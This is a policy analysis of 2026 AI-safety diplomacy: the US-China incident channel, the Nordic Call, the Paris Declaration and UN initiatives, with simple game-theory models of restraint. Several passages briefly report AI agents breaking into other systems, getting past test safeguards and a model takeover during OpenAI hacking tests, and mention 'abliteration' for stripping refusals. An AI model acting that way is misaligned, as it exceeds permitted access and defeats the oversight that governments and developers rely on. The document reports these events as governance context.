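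Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* records that the two governments had also agreed to a second round of talks. But the Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. A White House official and an acting State Department envoy had led the talks for the American side, and the envoy's post disappeared too.

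Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI in September, as *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported beforehand.

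On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty, and that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks. China's statement after the meeting listed AI among the topics but did not mention the proposal. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted to discuss protocols for the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state groups, including those in cyberspace (interview reported in Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

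China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators run this dialogue, whereas diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. The trade negotiators have the advantage of meeting often and having their leaders' attention, but a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could also interrupt the AI talks.

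### Two announcements and two names for the technology

On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The following night the White House announced the dialogue and the channel, and China confirmed both on 26 September.

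ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

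*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The term does not appear in the Chinese government's English text or in *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. The wording is mostly harmless because the Trump administration uses the term for all AI, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. An official who took "SI incident" literally might think the channel was only for systems more capable than people, even though a less capable model could also shut down a power grid.

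Neither text requires anything of developers. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary included neither subject. The two sides therefore have no joint commitment on minimum safeguards.

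China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). An incident involving a military model might belong in either channel, and each side might assume that the other was using the channel it was not itself monitoring.

### What happened in November

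Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It is unclear whether the dialogue also met. Two days earlier, the governments had still not announced a separate date for it, and press accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents but mention no session where officials worked on the channel.

Describing his conversation with Xi, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At APEC on the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

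The second statement has more substance. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that a human should always take part in such decisions. This goes well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the description in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) comes only from the US side, "major" is undefined, and a human who approves an AI's recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy the agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

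### Which incidents, whose staff and what next

As Bessent describes the channel, either government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This leaves much open, including whether a government would report an incident in which the other country was not the victim. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the US government could reasonably have decided that China did not need to know, because both companies are American. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. China was not the victim there either, but it might have wanted to check its own systems.

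An attack with an open-weight model would be harder still to classify. If criminals used a Chinese model to disable an American hospital, the developer and the Chinese government might not know until the hospital's investigators found out. A duty to warn about one's own models would be useless then, so the channel would help only if the victim's government could also use it to ask questions.

Nobody has announced who will staff the channel. The Treasury negotiated it but does not test AI models, and He Lifeng's team handles trade. Whoever answers an alert will need technical staff who can understand it and the authority to contact a minister at any hour. They will also depend on companies to report what has happened. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore questions whether the two sides will use such a channel effectively. *Despite trust deficit, US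 and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists the private sector among the elements the channel lacks.

The governments have not explained what should happen after an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of the response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The government receiving an alert would also need to know whether it may pass the warning to its hospitals and banks, and the sender would want some assurance that the recipient will not exploit the weakness the alert reveals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests starting with named contacts, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents. These could help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

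### The hotline of 1963 and the accidents agreement of 1971

A US–China incident channel is usually compared to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which actually carried written messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, important messages between the US and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teletype, a machine that prints messages sent from a distance, which gave each side time to translate and think.

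The 1963 memorandum defined an emergency no better than the texts of 2026 define an incident, but it did specify who would receive messages. Each government promised to keep the link working continuously and to promptly deliver any message to its head of government, who could then judge whether it was urgent. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, the Soviet Union could see that American aircraft were moving but not why. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that they were flying towards the scene only to investigate.

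In September 1971, eight years after agreeing to set up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union added the rules it lacked. The Accidents Measures Agreement required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Each country also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war.

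| | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When to use it** | In an emergency, as leaders judge | Listed nuclear incidents and warning-system alarms | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| **Who receives the message** | Head of government | The other government, mainly over the hotline | Not announced |
| **What the sender must do** | Keep the link working | Notify at once and try to make the weapon harmless | Not announced |
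| **Advance notice** | None | Missile launches beyond national territory towards the other side | None announced |

An AI version of the 1971 rules could be quite short. If a state lost control of a covered model that might reach the other's territory, it would report this and try to shut the model down. Each state would also report unexplained AI activity in its own nuclear warning systems, whoever seemed responsible. Following the rule on missile launches, states could give notice of unusually dangerous AI tests, although developers would be reluctant to reveal their schedules.

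The 1971 US–Soviet agreement is a weak precedent for AI in one respect. The two governments owned every weapon it covered and knew where those weapons were supposed to be, whereas private companies own most frontier models, and copies of the open-weight ones are widely distributed.

China's record with direct lines is also poor. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has sometimes withheld contact in a crisis to show displeasure, whereas Moscow generally treated such contact as a precaution. China might be less likely to withhold contact through a channel run by technical staff, because they could exchange facts without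 their leaders appearing to reconcile.

Regular contact in quiet periods should help too. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing body that draws on the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea. It finds that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides gain something practical. The AI dialogue is narrow enough so far, but its meetings depend on when the two countries' leaders hold summits.

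### When restraint is rational

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. Restraint here means holding a dangerous model back until its safeguards are ready. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both restrain. A state that restrains alone does worst, because it faces the same dangers from its rival's models and also falls behind. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B restrains. A's expected payoffs are:

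restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ ½. At *p* = 0.4, A expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it races. At *p* = 0.6, the figures are 2.8 and 2.6, so it chooses restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, and the earlier sea wall example is one too.

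If racing alone is instead worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting military superiority, restraint still yields 1 + 3*p*, but racing yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 whatever A believes about B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4.

People who disagree about whether the United States and China can cooperate mostly disagree about whether that number is closer to 3 or to 5. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", which implies a high number. A leader who thought the winner might lose control of its own system would choose a lower one. Better evidence about the danger can therefore change a state's choice even if its trust in its rival stays the same.

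### What an alert channel can and cannot change

An alert channel can keep an accident from destroying trust. Say A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is restraining its developers, and then an AI agent from B breaks into A's power grid. Suppose such a break-in happens in 10% of years if B restrains and in 40% if B races. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, A's confidence in B should fall to

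(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.22 ≈ 27%.

That is below one half, so A starts racing.

With a channel, B can send a prompt and detailed warning. Suppose it would do so 90% of the time if it was restraining its developers, but only 20% of the time if it was racing and had something to hide. After a warning, A's confidence that B is restraining its developers is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.032), or about 63%, so A continues to restrain its own and the accident does not end the cooperation.

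On the same figures, A's confidence stays at 27% if a racing state would send warnings just as readily as one that is not racing. To change A's confidence, a warning has to contain something that a dishonest government would be reluctant to reveal, such as logs that A can compare with its own. Silence also becomes more damaging once a channel exists. If B sends no warning, A's confidence drops to about 4%, although B may not have noticed the incident. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this is a realistic danger, so a channel meant to build trust also needs developers to monitor their models.

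A channel does much less to show that a state is restraining its developers. In the first table, a state that plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if the rival races, so it too wants to persuade the rival to restrain. Honest and dishonest states therefore both have a reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann identified this problem with promises in such games in 1990. Raising *p* above one half requires verifying what developers are doing.

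If racing alone is worth 5, no value of *p* is high enough for the channel to make restraint rational in a single round. The channel might still save lives. Suppose early warnings of accidents add half a point to every outcome for both sides. Each state is better off, but the comparison between racing and restraint does not change. This is the best argument for a channel between states that will not slow down, because they can benefit from the warnings without agreeing about the race.

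The channel could make racing slightly more attractive. Accidents are probably most frequent when both states race, so warnings may be worth most then. If warnings raise the value of mutual racing from 2 to 2.5 and change nothing else in the first table, the confidence A needs before it restrains rises from 50% to 60%. This is no reason to give up warnings, but the channel is not a substitute for safeguards.

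Repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state restrains until the other races, then races in every later round. If each round has a chance *d* of being followed by another, restraint is worth 4/(1 − *d*) in total, and racing now is worth 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good if *d* is one third or more. But each state must be able to see when the other has raced, and an incident channel does not show this. The threat of future racing also has no force if the first win ends the contest, as some people in both capitals seem to expect.

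### Shared vulnerabilities, chip controls and mistrust

People who expect cooperation usually expect it on a few problems where a state would gain very little by cheating. Neither government gains if a criminal group uses AI to attack banks in both countries, so the payoffs are closer to those in the first table, or better. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrower work, such as exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, exercises on AI-related risks and talks about terminology. Teng, a commentator in China Daily, calls such cooperation "responsible self-protection" and compares it with what Washington and Moscow did about nuclear risk.

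None of this requires friendly relations between the two governments. On Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that a long-running unofficial dialogue on military AI between Brookings and Tsinghua rests on mutual interest rather than "mutual trust". Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, thinks governments could begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust may get in the way.

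The sceptics have strong evidence about the wider US–China competition. On 8 September, three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with their government's knowledge. China called this groundless. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay that also described a Chinese lead in AI as a "grave danger" to the world. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for competition that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Harjani expects the competition to change little because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

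Chip controls are the most concrete obstacle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new limits to test the détente. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published shortly before the restrictions, accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting technology exports. Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

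These controls need not stop either side from sending a warning, and the two governments agreed to the channel while the controls were in force, but the controls do affect restraint. The table gives joint restraint the same value for both states, but if both hold back today, the United States keeps its lead and China stays second. Suppose China therefore values joint restraint at 2.5 instead of 4. It would then prefer to race even if it fully trusted the United States to hold back and racing alone was worth only 3. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, which fits this account. To get Chinese restraint, Washington would probably have to offer something that makes second place tolerable. The obvious candidate is access to chips, which US negotiators kept out of the September talks.

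## The leaders' call and the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026

While the United States and China were arranging their incident channel, other governments signed two non-binding texts on frontier AI without them. Norway and Finland began the first, a set of demands to companies and states, in September 2026. France hosted the second, the Paris Declaration, in November.

### The three demands of the Call

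In September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was already talking to foreign colleagues about AI. He argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It mentions AI systems that had recently got past test safeguards and into real systems, and makes three demands:

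1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
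3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call oddly addresses its demand for mandatory testing to companies, although a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Governments can, but the Call does not ask them to. The third demand is the most ambitious because it would give states an agreed point at which to meet, but the Call asks them only to "explore" it and does not say what the thresholds should be.

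When the Call was launched, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Call stayed open to other leaders, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

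Eriksen's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026) reports criticism from two Norwegian academics. Morten Goodwin, an AI professor, says that the Call has no real power and that signing it does not give a prime minister control over what an American company develops. Malcolm Langford, a law professor, calls it a promise to want rules, with no treaty, obligation or sanctions behind it. Langford is right that the Call creates no legal obligations. Goodwin's point is fair for most of the signatories but not for von der Leyen, whose Commission can fine American developers under the AI Act. Støre accepts that international control will not succeed without the United States and China.

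### Who signed in Paris

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text and the signatories as of the following day:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
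- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six of these governments but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing from the published lists. Google and Meta had promised the White House in September that they would hire outside auditors, so they probably did not decline because of a general objection to outside scrutiny.

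Britain, France and Japan had been missing from the Call, so their signatures on the Declaration are a real gain. DW (2025) reported that Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, while China supported it. This time Britain signed and China did not. But of the 20 countries that launched the Call, only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed the Declaration by 10 November. Germany, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the European Commission had not. At least 24 countries have signed one text or the other, so the possible coalition is much larger than the group that signed in Paris.

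### What the signatories promised

The Declaration has three headings: a common framework for evaluating models, responsibility, and early warning. Under each, it mixes firm promises with statements that something is important.

| Subject | What signatories commit or agree to | What they only recognise or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | Establish a common framework for testing and risk management; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The part existing networks of institutes can play; what the repository will hold |
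| **Responsibility of governments** | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | The need for laws on who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| **Responsibility of developers** | Disclose abilities, limits and known risks; support outside evaluation where "appropriate"; install shutdown mechanisms; work on clear governance | The risk from removed safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring and of protecting internal researchers |
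| **Incidents** | Information sharing, reporting and early warning in general; confidential channels for whistleblowers | The value of a common classification and prompt sharing; whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The evaluation framework would concentrate on misuse, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and on risks from autonomy, including loss of control. Manipulation is not listed. The Declaration does not define a frontier model or set a compute threshold, so the framework's drafters will have to decide which models it covers. They will also have to agree on how to run each test, because the American, British and Singaporean scores for one model were far apart in 2024.

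A standard format for findings would make results easier to compare, but the signatories promise to publish only what is "non-sensitive", and the text does not specify who decides what counts as sensitive. Suppose a company finds that its model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The company should keep the instructions secret, but other governments need to know that the model failed the test. The format could require every developer to publish which test it ran and whether the model passed, and let it withhold the rest.

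The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards may be the most useful one. It covers the whole life of a model and calls for independent evaluation and supervision by national authorities. It adds little in a country without such standards, but it includes standards that authorities have "established or recognized". Norway or Japan could therefore recognise another jurisdiction's standards, such as the EU's Code of Practice, without writing its own. This would provide the kind of interoperability a light-touch agreement needs.

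Developers promise shutdown mechanisms for operations "within their control", including training and internal use. This goes further than the EU's Act, which may not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratories. But the text does not specify when a developer must shut anything down. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after the takeover it found on 5 July. A shutdown mechanism would have prevented this only if someone had decided to use it, so a common framework should list events that require a pause.

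The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promise no particular defence against it. Their promise on outside evaluation is also weak, because they will support it where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". This allows a company that already works with outside testers to continue as before, and a company that does not to argue that its models are not risky enough.

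The signatories call rapid alert systems for incidents "essential" and say they are committed to early warning. On the details, they only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing information promptly, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Suppose a Canadian company's AI agent breaks into a Norwegian hospital's computer systems. The company should have a way to stop the agent if it still has control, but Canada has not promised to call Norway within any set time or named an official to do so.

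The incident text is better than most existing rules in one respect, because it covers "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as serious incidents. A reporting system based on it could therefore include near misses such as the one on 5 July. Employees who see such signals should also have a confidential way to tell a government, since policymakers commit to providing one.

The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the matters that need immediate results, but Canada's version omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the three headings gives one state a way to check whether another is keeping its promises.

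### The complaint that it lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Declaration lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. No signatory appears to have answered the group publicly. The Declaration seems to leave enforcement to national authorities, which would partly answer the criticism. That works where a law exists, but without shared limits, two authorities could enforce quite different rules and both comply with the Declaration.

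The Declaration is also weaker than the Call it cites. It replaces mandatory testing before release with support for outside evaluation where appropriate, and it drops the international institution and the capability thresholds. The text is probably vague because the governments wanted developers to sign it, rather than because of the great powers, neither of which signed. The Call makes firm demands of companies that did not have to agree to them, whereas the Declaration contains only what OpenAI, Microsoft and the others would accept.

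The companies' signatures still have some value because Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the most capable models in the world, and their promises apply wherever they work, even though the American government has promised nothing. If a developer wrote its Paris promises into its published framework, California law would bind it to them, as with the White House Accord.

### What a coalition can do without the great powers

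Sharing test results is the easiest thing for a coalition to do. Britain's AISI already tests leading American models and has examined a Chinese one, while most of the other signatories have far less capacity. If Sierra Leone could read British results in a standard format, it would know much more about the models sold in its own market than it could find out alone. But AISI can only give an early warning if it has access to models before release, and most of those models belong to American companies. The US government restricted foreign access to some frontier models in 2026 and could do so again.

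A coalition can also write standards that others adopt later. The Basel Committee began in 1974 with a small group of rich countries, and many others used its capital rules before they became members. China joined only in 2009. This is an encouraging precedent for the Paris framework, but the United States belonged to the Basel Committee from the start, and foreign banks wanted to do business there. The Paris signatories have no comparable leverage over AI developers.

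They do have markets, and could make compliance with the framework a condition of government contracts. Finland, France and the Netherlands already apply the EU's rules, so most of the added leverage would come from Britain, Japan and Canada. The Declaration does not mention procurement or market access. Importing states would also be tempted to accept a private deal, just as they would under the Global Compact.

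Some people want middle powers to go further and build advanced models together. Bengio and others proposed this a year before the Declaration in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), which two of the Forum's officials co-signed. The paper warns that countries without their own models or hardware will have to choose "between dependence and weakness". A joint model would give a coalition a developer it could regulate, but it would cost far more than anything the governments agreed in Paris and would add another competitor to the race.

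### What it cannot do

A coalition cannot make outsiders careful. Suppose ten developers could each release a dangerous open-weight model next year, and each has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If five of them join a coalition and cut their own chance to 1%, the total falls to

1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.95⁵) ≈ 26%.

If all ten states joined, the total chance of disaster would fall to about 10%. A partial coalition is therefore worth having, even though one careless outsider can still cause the disaster. But if the five outsiders respond by rushing to take customers from their slower rivals, and each one's chance of causing a disaster rises from 5% to 8%, the total is 37% and the coalition achieves very little. The case for starting with willing states depends heavily on how outsiders react, which nobody has measured.

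The signatories also cannot inspect most of the world's AI computers, because these are in data centres in the United States and China that they have no right to enter. They therefore cannot give either country the evidence it would need to trust the other's restraint.

Another risk is that Beijing may reject the framework as a rival bloc's product if it becomes an established standard before China has helped to write it. The United States has already rejected global governance of AI on principle. Governments may also feel that signing is enough. Langford suspects that politicians want to show they are taking charge while knowing they have no power over American companies.

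The alternative is to wait for the great powers, which so far have neither agreed on common risk thresholds nor published rules for their incident channel. A coalition could at least have a tested text ready when they want one, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did before Chernobyl. It could invite American and Chinese scientists to help design the tests from the beginning, to avoid writing a text that only its members will accept. The international network of institutes would be a convenient starting point because the United States is a member, though China is not.

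### After the signatures

The Declaration sets no deadline for the framework, the standard format or the repository, and does not schedule another meeting. The Call has no timetable either.

Some signatories are cooperating in pairs. Britain and Canada had already agreed in October to share information about frontier risks and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway said in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they would explore sharing AI testing methods and work towards more interoperable international governance. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Declaration. It also covers joint development of AI for defence, which the Paris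 text does not address.

The clearest opportunity to bring in the absent powers is the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during that presidency, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that London still planned to take international AI standards to the G20 after the Paris meeting. The signatories will have to write their framework before the G20 can discuss it.

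## The United Nations route and the demand for access

By 20 November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the call that Norway and Finland started, and 17 states had endorsed the Paris Declaration, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of the United Nations' 193 members build no frontier models and had no part in earlier agreements about them, so the UN is the obvious place to include them. Many want computing power, skills and a say in the rules before they accept any limits.

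### Three bodies and their powers

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, and the General Assembly adopted its terms of reference in August 2025, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* records. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can therefore report that outsiders can't check a company's safety claims, but it can't tell governments to require an outside test.

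The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, and its first full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report found that most of the test data government experts see is what developers choose to share. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and they broadly agreed on the report, so it is hard to dismiss as one bloc's opinion. The Panel could review a compute threshold under its present mandate, as Stauffacher proposes, but states would still have to adopt the figure.

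The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days. The first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the meeting's two chairs, in their summary, saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Extreme risks are not among them, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety and red lines as priorities in his speech there.

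Rebecca Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the Geneva discussions on safety. Finlay thinks the scientists and diplomats are working on separate tracks. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), the two ask for a formal way to bring the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue before its next session, in New York in May 2027. They also want every new system to be independently tested against agreed thresholds before release, which goes well beyond the chairs' summary.

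The Security Council has much greater powers. It can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, although any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. France convened a Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the four invited speakers wanted:

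- Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify them, common tests and a system of notification.
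- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for most of what a light-touch agreement contains. The meeting appears to have ended without a resolution. The General Assembly can set up AI bodies without American consent, but it cannot require anyone to follow their advice. The Security Council can bind all member states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

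### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The hosts planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. At the close, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its elements, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

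Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. This approach is close to interoperability and should make the text easier to accept. However, Guterres also wants independent oversight, and an overseer needs a legal right to examine models. A framework that is not regulation cannot grant that right, so the countries where developers work would have to grant it in their own laws.

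The summit's Call to Action mostly urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris text to get access to markets. That requirement would give the text's signatories some leverage. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for most of the year Guterres set for it.

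### American and Chinese views of a UN role

The United States let the General Assembly adopt the Panel's terms of reference without a vote in August 2025. It then objected strongly to the Panel and requested a recorded vote on its members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting alongside it. In September 2026, President Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). A day later, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify constraining AI "with new global governance structure". He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

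China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the same meeting against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and called on countries to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology. His position is friendlier to developing countries than the American one, but it would not restrain developers of AI.

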